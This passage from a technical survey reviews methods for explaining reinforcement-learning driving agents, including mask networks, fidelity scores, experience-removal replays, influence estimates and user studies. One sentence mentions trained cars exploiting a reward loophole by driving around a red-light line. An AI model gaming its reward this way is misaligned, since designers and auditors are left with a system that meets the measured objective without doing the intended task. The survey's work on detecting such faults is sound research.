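Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, remove the absolute value by assuming that a random action is never better on average than the policy's own. The masked agent then cannot outperform the original, so closing the gap means making the masked agent's reward as high as possible. To prevent the mask network from leaving every action alone, they add a bonus α for each masked step:

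R′ = R + α × m

where m is 1 if the mask network randomises the action and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.5 in the braking example, masking at 40 metres earns 0.5 and costs 0.2, so it is worthwhile. At 9 metres it earns 0.5 and costs 110.

Ordinary PPO can optimise this objective. For the driving agent described below, training the mask network took about 25 hours, compared with 30 for StateMask. The two methods gave explanations of similar quality in all eight of RICE's tasks, and changing α from 0.0001 to 0.01 made little difference.

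However, the assumption fails when the policy makes a serious mistake. Suppose a policy drives well except that it holds its speed at 9 metres and hits the pedestrian. Replacing that action with braking raises the return by 110. A mask network that maximises reward will therefore mask this step and score it as unimportant, although it caused the crash. StateMask's original objective would not mask the step, because doing so changes the return.

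The StateMask study had already found this problem in a closely related design. On four games with weaker agents, a mask network trained to maximise reward gave poor explanations, because it could win by randomising the steps that had made the agent lose. In the board game Breakthrough, the masked agent's reward differed from the original by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask. StateMask's objective is therefore the safer choice for investigating crashes, even though RICE's own tests showed no loss of quality.

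### The fidelity score

Both studies measure explanation quality with a fidelity score. The researchers select a continuous stretch of steps that the explanation ranks as important and replay the drive up to its start. The agent then takes random actions until the stretch ends, and its policy completes the drive. The score is

fidelity = log(d/d_max) − log(l/L)

Here d is the size of the change in total reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the whole drive. The following example uses natural logarithms, with L = 200 steps and d_max = 100.

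| Steps randomised | Change in reward | d/d_max | l/L | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

A score of zero means the stretch affects the reward only in proportion to its length. The 40-step stretch changes the reward most, but it scores lower than the first stretch because it is four times as long.

The score is a limited measure of whether an explanation is right. It ignores whether the reward rises or falls, so a stretch where random actions prevent a crash can score as high as one where they cause one. It also uses the same intervention that trained the mask network. A high score shows that random actions at those moments change the reward, but not why the policy acted as it did.

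### Retraining a driving agent from its critical moments

If critical moments determine an agent's performance, practising them should improve it. RICE tested this in MetaDrive with a PPO agent that had to cross a stream of traffic and reach its destination. The agent received data on the road and its own movement, and controlled steering, acceleration and braking. The reward encouraged forward motion and a suitable speed, and penalised collisions and leaving the road.

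For about a quarter of training rounds, the researchers ran the old policy, found the most critical state in that drive and restarted the simulator from that state. The other rounds began from ordinary starting points. The agent also received a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, to encourage exploration.

| Further training | Mean final reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | 2.25 |
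| Ordinary starts only, no exploration bonus | 13.37 | 3.10 |
| Ordinary starts and randomly chosen states | 11.72 | 1.77 |
| Ordinary starts and critical states found by StateMask | 16.28 | 2.33 |
| Ordinary starts and critical states found by RICE | 17.03 | 1.65 |
| Critical states only, StateMask's original method | 7.62 | 1.77 |

Comparing randomly chosen states with those found by RICE is the most informative test, because only the choice of states differs. The gap of 5.3 points is about three times either standard deviation, which is good evidence that the mask network found useful states to practise from. The 3.7-point advantage over ordinary training is less certain, because ordinary training has a standard deviation of 3.1. The difference between the two mask networks is too small to favour either.

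Restarting only from critical states made the agent worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they examined in a separate task where an agent modified malware to evade a detector. After training only from critical states, that agent succeeded 51% of the time from those states but only 36% from ordinary starts. A driving agent trained this way might likewise become good at escaping from a dangerous lane change but worse at handling the approach to one.

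These results measure reward, not crash rate. The reward also increases with progress and speed, so an agent that crashes just as often but later in the drive could score higher. Without separate counts of collisions and arrivals, the rise from 10.30 to 17.03 does not show that the car became safer.

In one drive, the car moved across two lanes into the path of another car and crashed. RICE marked the lane change, which came well before the impact, as critical, and the retrained agent took a different route and arrived safely. The lane change is a plausible cause of the crash, but the retrained policy may also differ from the old one at many other steps. A direct test would be to keep the old policy, change only the lane choice and check whether the car still crashes.

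*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to several learning agents. Each agent has its own mask network, and the agents share which states they have already randomised so that they don't repeat each other's tests. Maliha and Hougen report higher fidelity than earlier methods on tasks that include a highway with several cars.

The policies keep learning while the mask networks train, so the experiment, unlike StateMask, doesn't explain a finished policy. Part of the training objective pulls the average mask output toward 0.5. A network could satisfy that part by scoring every state 0.5, so finding the important states depends on additional terms that preserve the agent's reward.

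### Delicate moments and mistaken decisions

The main weakness of masking for driving is that a random action at speed is harmful almost anywhere. As in the empty road problem, a high importance score may show only that a wrong action would be harmful at that moment, even if there is no risk of the policy making a mistake.

In the braking example, letting the car swerve into the parked cars made even the quiet moment at 40 metres look fairly critical. Randomising several steps makes that moment even harder to tell from the one at 9 metres. If the car chooses randomly among the three actions for ten steps, the chance that it never swerves is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. A fidelity test that randomises ten steps would therefore cause a crash almost every time, whether it began at 40 metres or at 9.

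A better test for driving would sample the replacement from actions the car might realistically take. The sampling could use a model of human driving or the policy's own probabilities, but if the policy gives a bad action a very high probability, sampling from it would rarely produce a good one. The researcher can also test one specific alternative, such as braking. Irfan and colleagues go further and let a better agent take over, as the next section describes.

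Even when the experiment uses realistic alternative actions, an important decision is not necessarily a mistake. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so restarting training there teaches it little. They suggest filtering critical states by whether the policy has settled on an action, or by how much its value estimates still differ from what happens next.

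A researcher can look for mistakes directly by keeping the sign of the change in return and examining the best alternative action as well as the average. Suppose a policy crashes where one of nine actions would avoid the crash and the other eight cause it. Replacing the policy's action hardly improves the return on average, but the one successful action shows that the crash was avoidable.

### Finding critical moments in video

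Masking requires control of the agent, but recordings often show only what happened. A dashcam video does not record how hard the driver pressed the brake. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only the frames of an episode and its final return.

Their method trains one network to predict the return from the video and another, the detector, to give each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the detector toward three goals:

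- The frames with high weights should be enough to predict the return.
- As few frames as possible should have high weights.
- The remaining frames should be useless for predicting the return.

In a maze with a locked door, the detector's choices matched the moments people had marked as critical with an F1 score of 80%, compared with 69% when it used only the first goal. Both missed and false detections lower this score. The detector also used earlier events, giving a weight of 0.81 to moments when the agent opened a door while carrying the key it needed and 0.67 when it did so without the key.

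A frame can predict the outcome without influencing it. A picture of a wrecked car predicts a poor return, but by then no decision can help. Liu and colleagues therefore also disturbed a Pong agent's actions in the 30 highest-ranked frames. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points, compared with 65 for EDGE, an earlier method that also needs the agent's actions and policy.

The detector worked poorly on new policies when it was trained on only one policy's games. Disturbing the frames it chose reduced the win rate of policies trained from other random seeds by only 31 points, while disturbing 30 random frames reduced it by 63. Training the detector on games from several policies raised the reduction to 85 points. A detector trained on one version of a driving policy could therefore mislead engineers about the next version. The experiments covered a maze and two Atari games, so the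 method remains untested on driving.

### Causal importance over time

Wang and colleagues measure what influences an agent's actions instead of what influences its reward. They change one feature of the state by a small amount δ and calculate

importance = |new action − original action| / δ

A saliency map can use the same formula, but it changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. This can create an impossible scene, such as a car that has moved forward one metre without getting closer to the obstacle ahead. Wang and colleagues use a causal model, a set of equations describing how the inputs affect each other, so moving the car forward also shortens its distance to the obstacle.

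Their driving example is a simulated car that starts from rest and must stop at the end of a road in the shortest possible time. The best policy accelerates as hard as it can, then brakes as hard as it can once the remaining distance falls to a fixed value. The importance of the car's position peaks at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches to braking. Far from the switching point, a small change in position would not change the action. A saliency map would give position no importance at any time, because the policy's only input is the remaining distance.

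To measure influence over longer periods, the researchers link copies of the causal model, one for each time step. They can then change an earlier state or action and calculate its effect on a later action. In the card game Blackjack, earlier actions had less influence on the agent's final decision than later ones.

In a crash investigation, this measure shows when the policy changed its behaviour, but not whether it did so in time. If a faulty policy in the braking example began to brake at 5 metres, the importance would peak there, even though the crash had become unavoidable at 8 metres. The method also needs a person to specify which features affect which others, or an algorithm to infer this from data. Wang and colleagues expect this to be difficult for camera images, where many features interact.

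### Why the simulator must be able to restart

Training a mask network involves many random actions, which would be unacceptable on a public road. RICE used about 2.4 million steps for its driving agent. Retraining from critical states and testing fidelity require researchers to return to a chosen moment, sometimes many times.

The method of Grushin and colleagues works best in a simulator that can save and reload any state and always produces the same result from the same actions. If the simulator is repeatable but cannot save states, the researcher can replay every action from the start. If it can save states but includes chance events, the researcher must run the original and altered drives many times each and compare averages. If it can neither save states nor repeat a drive exactly, the method does not work.

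A complete saved state of a traffic simulation includes the vehicles' positions and speeds, the timing of the traffic lights, any memory in the driving policy and the plans of the simulated road users. Suppose another car was about to change lanes when the researcher saved the state. If that plan is lost on reloading, the car may stay in its lane, and the researcher may credit the new action with preventing a crash that would not have happened under the original action either.

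A crash on a real road cannot be restarted, so investigators would first have to reconstruct it in a simulator. Replaying the recorded traffic is a poor choice because the other cars don't react. If the changed decision is to brake, a car behind that would have slowed down may instead hit the braking car. Simulated drivers can react, but the result then depends on how realistically they behave.

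## Experiments that remove past experiences from training

To find out which training experiences led an agent to make a decision, researchers can remove certain experiences from the training record, rebuild the policy without them and check which decisions change. Changing an action during a drive can show that a decision mattered, but not how the agent learned to make it. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan and colleagues removed experiences in this way to ask whether a driving agent's decisions come from the crashes and near misses in its training.

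### The task and the training log

The car drives a 232-metre loop of city streets in CARLA, with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who crosses in 80% of the training episodes. The policy is a table of action values. A state consists of seven features, each divided into ranges: the car's speed, its steering, its offset from the lane centre, its direction relative to the route, the type of any nearby object, the gap to that object and whether it is in the car's path.

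The agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 50 for finishing. It loses 0.1 per decision and 0.4 for standing still unnecessarily. Event penalties are separate. Leaving the road costs 100 points and ends the episode, and a collision also carries a penalty and ends it. Four minor hazards cost 1 point each:

- driving at 1.5 m/s or faster within 4 metres of a pedestrian who is on or entering the car's path
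- letting a corner of the car enter the oncoming lane
- letting a corner of the car leave the road
- coming within 2 metres of an object ahead or 1 metre of an object beside the car

Training had six stages, from a straight road to the full loop with both objects, and each stage started from the previous stage's table. Irfan and colleagues logged every table update and labelled the update a bad experience if one of these six events occurred. The final 1,200 episodes of the full task produced 344,627 updates, of which 75,614 were bad experiences. A collision or road departure ends the episode, so at most 1,200 of the bad experiences were of those kinds and at least 98% were minor hazards.

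### Three replays of the same log

The final table depends only on the starting table, the recorded transitions and the step sizes. Irfan and colleagues could therefore replay the log and calculate exactly what the table would have contained if some entries in the log had been different. They compared three versions:

- The complete agent uses every update, which reproduces the trained table exactly.
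- The agent without bad experiences skips every update in which an event occurred.
- The agent without penalties keeps all the updates, and episodes still end after a crash, but the rewards no longer include the event penalties.

Each agent then drove from 40 starting positions that were not part of its training. The table gives the number of drives that reached the goal.

| Training stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | Complete agent | Without bad experiences | Without penalties |
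|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Neither altered agent finished any drives on the full task, but the effect appeared in only three of the six stages. Removing the bad experiences lowered the success rate in the loop and the full task, and removing only the penalties lowered it in those two stages and the pedestrian stage. All other differences were at most two drives.

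Removing a fifth of the updates might harm an agent whatever those updates contain. Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the effect may come from the amount removed. Two results suggest that the content also matters. Removing 32% of the updates did no harm in the parked-vehicle stage, although that task is easier. The agent without penalties kept every update, yet it did as badly on the full task as the agent with updates removed, and worse in the loop and pedestrian stages.

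Keeping a bad experience without its penalty can do more harm than removing the experience entirely, because the agent still learns from the rest of the reward. Suppose cutting a corner gains 1.2 metres per decision and staying in the lane gains 1 metre. With the 1-point penalty, cutting the corner earns 0.2, so the agent learns to stay in the lane. Without the penalty, it earns 1.2, so every recorded instance teaches the agent to favour cutting corners.

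Removing the experience can cause a different problem by leaving the action's value too high. Irfan and colleagues show this in CliffWalking, a small grid task in which the agent must walk around a cliff. The agent trained on all its experiences assigns a value of −109.17 to stepping over the edge from the start. The agent trained without the falls keeps the initial value of 0 for that step, so it falls off repeatedly until time runs out.

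### Tracing a single decision

Irfan and colleagues explain a decision by asking why the complete agent chose its action rather than the action of an agent that failed. In the three affected stages, they found 143 cases in which the complete agent reached the goal and an altered agent failed from the same start. In 140 of these, the complete agent would have acted differently in at least one of the failing agent's last ten decisions, and they selected the last such decision. Removing duplicates with the same stage, state and failing agent left 47 decisions.

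For each decision, the researchers searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the complete agent's choice. The candidates came from the same state and from the states that the two actions led to. If the failing agent was the one without bad experiences, they removed the group from the log. If it was the one without penalties, they removed only the group's penalties. They then replayed the whole log with everything else unchanged.

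Removing a group of past experiences from training made the complete agent switch to the failing agent's action in 46 of the 47 cases. The median group contained one experience, and removing a single experience was enough to change 25 decisions. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at the failing action in the same state, and those attempts had taken the car partly or fully off the road or into the oncoming lane.

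Editing all the bad experiences turns the complete agent into the failing one, so some set of edits was certain to produce the failing action. The 46 switches are therefore not very surprising, and the informative result is how few experiences need to be edited to cause a switch.

Near ties may partly explain the small groups. On the full task, the median gap between the two highest action values was 0.009. Even on a table entry's hundredth update, a 1-point penalty lowers the entry by about 0.06, more than six times that gap. In 5 of the 47 cases, the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose, and 4 were exact ties that it settled by the order of the action list.

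Irfan and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, and this never changed the decision. This is a weak test when the agent learns a table, because each update directly changes only one entry. In a more demanding test, they removed ordinary experiences of the failing action in the same state. This changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so some decisions also depended on ordinary experiences.

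### The road departure in episode 435

In one case, the complete agent brakes and steers left, while the agent trained without bad experiences accelerates straight ahead and leaves the road. The search found a single explanation, an experience from training episode 435 in which the agent accelerated straight ahead in the same state and left the road. This experience lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53.

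Irfan and colleagues replayed the log with this experience intact, with only its penalty removed, and with the whole experience removed. The margin is the value of braking and steering left minus the value of accelerating straight ahead.

| Road departure in episode 435 | Margin | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its penalty | 6.14 | Brake and steer left |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | Brake and steer left |
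| Removed | −1.49 | Accelerate straight ahead |

The penalty accounts for 6.14 − 0.48 = 5.66 points of the margin, and the event itself accounts for 0.48 − (−1.49) = 1.97 points. Most of the preference therefore comes from the penalty, but the event alone is enough to make the agent brake.

Even without a penalty, the event can lower the action's value because the agent loses the reward for the rest of the drive. Suppose the value of driving straight is 40, the step size is 0.06 and the last step earns nothing apart from a penalty of −100. Skipping the update leaves the value at 40. Updating without the penalty gives 40 + 0.06 × (0 − 40) = 37.6, and updating with it gives 40 + 0.06 × (−100 − 40) = 31.6. The lost future reward lowers the value by 2.4, and the penalty lowers it by another 6.

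The distinction is useful to a developer who is considering reducing the penalty. If this one penalty were zero, the agent would still prefer to brake, though by a small margin. If the penalty had accounted for the whole preference, reducing it could make the car drive off the road. Reducing the penalty for every road departure could have a different result, because it would also change many other values.

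### Handing over before the failure

Irfan and colleagues tested whether the last differing decision came early enough to matter. They let the failing agent drive up to that point and then handed control to the complete agent. They repeated the drive with a version of the complete agent that lacked the group of bad experiences given as the explanation. They tried ten cases and excluded one because the car deviated from the original drive before the handover.

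The complete agent reached the goal in three of the remaining nine cases. Without the explaining group of experiences, it failed in all nine, with the same event and after the same number of decisions as the original failing agent. The three recoveries therefore depended on those experiences. This is the strongest evidence that the explanations matter for driving, but it comes from only three drives, and the researchers had already used the starting positions of those drives to decide when training could move on.

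In the other six cases, the handover came one to four decisions (0.2 to 0.8 seconds) before the car left the road, and the complete agent could not save the drive. These drives had therefore gone wrong before the last differing decision, at least by the complete agent's standard. A bad experience may explain why the complete agent would have braked at that decision, while the car left the road because of its speed or position when it entered the turn.

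Handing control to the complete agent at earlier decisions would show when it could still have recovered, although a more skilled driver might recover from a later one. The complete agent had passed through the explained state on its own drive in only 38 of the 140 cases, so it may have had little practice at recovering from there.

### What a fixed log leaves out

Replaying the log without an experience keeps all later driving as it was, so it measures what that experience contributed to this particular table. It doesn't show what would have happened if the car had never had the experience. Without the road departure in episode 435, the agent might have driven differently in episode 436 and encountered other hazards, and the rule-based teacher might have intervened at different moments.

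Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so testing one table from 40 starting positions doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same result. The seven features can also give physically different situations the same state, so an "earlier attempt in the same state" may have happened on a different part of the road.

### Removing groups of recordings from neural agents

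In a neural network, one update changes weights that affect many states, so measuring an experience's effect exactly requires retraining without it. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, estimated that this retraining would take about 462 days for a simulated humanoid robot, even if they removed experiences in groups of 5,000.

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from fixed recordings. To reduce the number of training runs, they sorted recorded episodes or parts of episodes into eight to ten clusters of similar behaviour. For each cluster, they trained a new agent on all the other data. They attributed a decision to the cluster whose removal changed the action most. If clusters tied, they chose the one whose removal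 changed the data least.

In a grid world, one decision depended partly on recordings from distant parts of the grid. This is plausible because value spreads backward from later states. Looking only at similar past situations can therefore miss a cause. In the submarine game Seaquest, removing one cluster reduced the expected return at the start from 86 to 3.

However, all eight retrained Seaquest agents chose a different action from the original in 90% to 94% of states, whichever cluster was missing. The missing cluster may not be the reason, since the change was similarly large after every removal. Training another agent on the complete data with a different random seed would show how much decisions vary from run to run.

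Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce these results. Among other claims, they tested whether an agent trained on fewer recordings estimates a lower return at the start. In Deshmukh and colleagues' own Seaquest results, however, two of the eight retrained agents estimated a slightly higher return than the original. Another problem is that a long recording can contain several behaviours, so Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute actions to shorter segments instead.

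### Estimating influence from gradients

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, estimate how individual training records influence a PPO agent's actions without retraining the agent. They calculate how training on one record would change the network's weights and compare this with the change that would make a given action more likely. The score is positive if the two changes point in similar directions.

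Suppose a network has two weights, and the log-probability of braking rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and falls by 1 per unit of the second. If training on a record raises the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, the score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so training on that record makes braking more likely.

One test used a simulated highway and examined the decision to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive estimated advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations where the car was also following another vehicle closely. By the end, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

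In another task, the records that most harmed learning often had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so the agent learned to repeat bad actions or avoid good ones. After harmful records were filtered out, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds to match ordinary PPO, depending on the task. Randomly deleting records made the agents worse, so the scores contain useful information.

These scores cover only one round of training, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not clearly show what the agent would have done without a record. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows a record's effect through later rounds. In a spacecraft-landing task, some records that looked harmful within one round were beneficial in the long run.

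Liu and colleagues also compared their estimates with the actual effect of removing records and retraining the agent. On two simulated robots, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient method. Even a correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in the ranking. Filtering with these estimates still reduced the new experience needed by an average of 43% across six tasks. A score can therefore improve training and still be too unreliable to explain a particular crash.

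Their method can also account for how a record affects the data the agent collects later, an effect that Irfan and colleagues' replay leaves out. Including this effect barely changed the correlations. This suggests that a fixed log may be a reasonable approximation over short periods, but the test covered only two rounds of training and did not involve driving.

### Switching off an experience inside the network

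Hiraoka and colleagues avoid retraining by assigning each group of 5,000 experiences a random half of the network's weights. Only that half learns directly from the group. To estimate how the agent would behave without those experiences, they use the other half. For the humanoid robot, this took about one day, compared with an estimated 462 days for retraining.

As a check, they tested whether the half trained on a group of experiences fitted that group better than the other half did. It did for more than 90% of experiences when they tested value estimates, and for more than 70% to 90%, depending on the robot, when they tested the policy. This shows that the method separates the experiences to some degree, but the check does not compare the method's estimates with real retraining.

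Switching off the most harmful group of experiences raised the return of a one-legged robot from about 1,000 to over 3,000 in the two worst of ten training runs. Some of the harmful experiences involved stumbling or falling, but the agent in Irfan and colleagues' study needed its bad experiences to drive well. A penalty therefore does not show whether an experience helped or harmed the policy.

### Methods tested on imitation learning

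Two related methods trace how demonstrations influence networks that learn from them without a reward. *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each simulated demonstration would help a particular driving planner. Adding the quarter estimated to help most raised one planner's benchmark score from 84.8 to 88.3, compared with 85.7 for a random quarter and 85.5 for the whole set. The rankings differed markedly between planners, so a list of helpful or harmful demonstrations for one planner may not apply to another.

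In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faulty demonstrations in the training data of simple controllers, so they knew which demonstrations their method should find. On a pendulum task where 5% to 10% of the demonstrations were faulty, the method ranked every faulty demonstration as more suspicious than every sound one. On a landing task where 10% were faulty, it ranked a faulty demonstration above a sound one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each result comes from three training runs, and none of the tasks involved driving a car.

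Irfan and colleagues' table offers a similar test for reinforcement learning, because replay gives the exact effect of every edit to the log. They suggest using the table as a reference for approximate methods. For example, a researcher could apply a gradient method to the same agent and check whether the method identifies the road departure in episode 435.

Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that estimates an action's value as a weighted average of the outcomes of a few similar recorded examples. It rejects actions too unlike anything in the recordings. An auditor can then see which examples supported a decision without estimating their influence afterwards. The researchers tested the controller on simulated control tasks and healthcare data, not on driving. It still relies on a neural network to judge which examples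 are similar.

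## Studies of people who use explanations, and comparisons with careful drivers

An explanation may describe an agent correctly and still not help anyone judge it. To test this, researchers show people the same agents in different ways and measure how well they can tell a good agent from a bad one. Researchers also model how a careful human driver would respond to a dangerous situation, then compare a self-driving car with the model.

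### Summaries made of important moments

Someone who watches a driving agent for an hour may see little except ordinary traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that picks out the moments where the agent's choice matters most. It scores each state as

importance = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

It selects five high-scoring moments from 50 simulated games and shows each in a 40-step clip, so the viewer also sees what came before and after.

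Amir and Amir tested the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm on three agents that had practised Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Agents with more practice scored higher. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The summaries showed moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, random moments or the start of the agent's play.

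People's odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random moments, and 12 times as high as with the opening moments. If people chose correctly half the time with random moments, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean they chose correctly about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening moments were especially misleading when people compared the two agents that differed most in skill, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. A short test ride in a self-driving car could similarly mislead a passenger.

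People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random moments, but they felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out.

The five clips in a summary can also show nearly identical scenes. To avoid this, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, lets a new moment replace only the most similar clip already in the summary. In an experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents were about four times as high with this version as with the original. Many participants explained their choice by mentioning a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

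For driving, the importance formula has two weaknesses that it shares with other measures based on an agent's own action values. If the agent has not learned that pedestrians matter, its summary may not show any, and a quiet moment on an empty road can score as high as an emergency. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

### When people take control

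Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing an agent's critical states helps people decide when to take control from it. Their first experiment had 72 participants and used the video game Pong. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error. One group saw no states and learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. Participants then said whether they would take over in each of six situations.

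When a set showed the agent taking a wrong action, people trusted it less and took over more often in some situations. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly when the set omitted a critical state or included a harmless one. Omissions are hard to spot because the viewer has to notice, for example, that red lights never appear. Almost half of the people who had seen only correct actions still wanted to take over in a similar critical situation.

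The second experiment used a simulated highway and 60 participants. The researchers trained one policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Each participant saw both policies through either ten critical states, a minute of driving, or randomly chosen states.

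People who had seen the critical states chose to take over significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups made no such distinction. Those who had seen critical states also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice to take over was therefore a more sensitive measure than the trust ratings.

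Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take over from either policy. This is a risk if the worse policy fails in a situation that its ten examples do not cover.

### Showing the result of another action

A critical state shows what an agent did, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested COViz, a method that shows both. At a chosen moment on a simulated highway, the simulator makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets its policy drive for seven more steps. A video shows this alternative drive next to the real one.

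The researchers trained three agents with different reward weights for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent and judged which of two reward terms had more weight for that agent. The studies tested four formats: COViz, bars showing the value of each reward term (reward decomposition), COViz with the bars, and plain videos. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one format, while the 49 people in the second saw all the formats except plain videos.

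| Format | Correct, first study | Satisfaction (1–7), first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction (1–7), second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 31% | 5.40 | – | – |
| COViz | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |

Both studies found a clear benefit from combining the formats. It is less certain that either format helps much alone. Amitai and colleagues describe both formats as better than random guessing, but if each question had only two possible answers, guessing would get 50% right.

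Plain videos had the highest satisfaction rating and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, even though it was the least accurate of the three formats. Twenty-six ranked the combination last, and one called it too confusing.

The choice of scenes also mattered. Amitai and colleagues first tried moments with a large gap between action values, but the agent returned to its original path after one different action, so the two drives looked almost identical. They then chose moments where the two drives reached states with very different values after seven steps.

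### Finding a faulty reward

The highway task resembles an audit of a reward function, because participants had to infer the agent's reward weights from its driving. But none of the three rewards contained a deliberate fault, and the questions named the terms to compare. Real auditors may not know what to look for. For example, the designers of the cars trained in Tartu had not anticipated the loophole that the cars used when they drove around the red-light line.

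Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to ask people to find a faulty driving policy or reward. Atakishiyev and colleagues noted in 2024 that research on explanations for end-to-end driving had mainly aimed to increase public trust and transparency, and had not thoroughly examined safety. A direct test would give engineers several policies, one trained with a known loophole, and count how many find the faulty policy with and without an explanation. The three studies above recruited members of the public online, so their results may not apply to engineers.

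### A model of a careful driver

Crash statistics let us judge a self-driving car without explaining its decisions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. A crash rate cannot show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash.

Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) built a model to answer that question. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the model, which Waymo (2026) calls the Reference Driver, or ReD. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, predicts when an attentive person would react. ReD also predicts what the person would do and how they would adjust as the situation changes.

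At each time step, ReD works as follows:

1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from the car's apparent size and how quickly that size grows. If the growth is too slow for a person to notice, the model doesn't register it.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other car, giving more weight to those that follow traffic rules. Once the other car breaks a rule, this preference weakens.
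3. It calculates how badly its current plan is likely to turn out. The worse the prospect, the more "surprise" it adds to a running total.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan. Otherwise it continues with the old one.

For a given closing speed, a car's apparent size grows at a rate roughly proportional to 1/distance², so it grows four times more slowly at twice the distance. This is why people can be slow to notice that a distant car is braking. The running total adds a second delay, which is shorter in more urgent situations. If the threshold is 1, a conflict that adds 0.25 per step triggers a new plan after four steps, and one that adds 0.5 triggers it after two.

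When ReD makes a new plan, it compares a limited number of options for braking, steering and accelerating. It favors options that maintain speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh control movements, keep a safe distance, and prevent a collision or make it less severe. It also favors options that would provide information to reduce its uncertainty, although this made little difference in the conflicts tested. These criteria resemble the terms of a driving reward, but the researchers adjusted the model to match how people drive rather than to drive as well as possible.

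In one simulation, ReD followed a car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds. After the car ahead braked, ReD took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond. Moving the foot to the brake took 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with people in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

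| Conflict | Human data | Main match | Main difference or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Earlier studies of braking | Longer gaps led to slower responses, and greater urgency to harder braking | Too little human data to test when ReD swerves |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 simulator drives for each of three paths | Direction of swerving and frequent collisions on the middle path | ReD steered at least 0.5 seconds later on the shallowest path |
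| A car turns right into the lane without yielding | 26 simulator drives for each of two versions | Median response times mostly within 0.2 seconds | ReD crashed slightly less often when the other car did not stop first |

The third conflict is the best evidence that the model works beyond the situations used to adjust it, but it is only one new kind of conflict and involves only one other vehicle.

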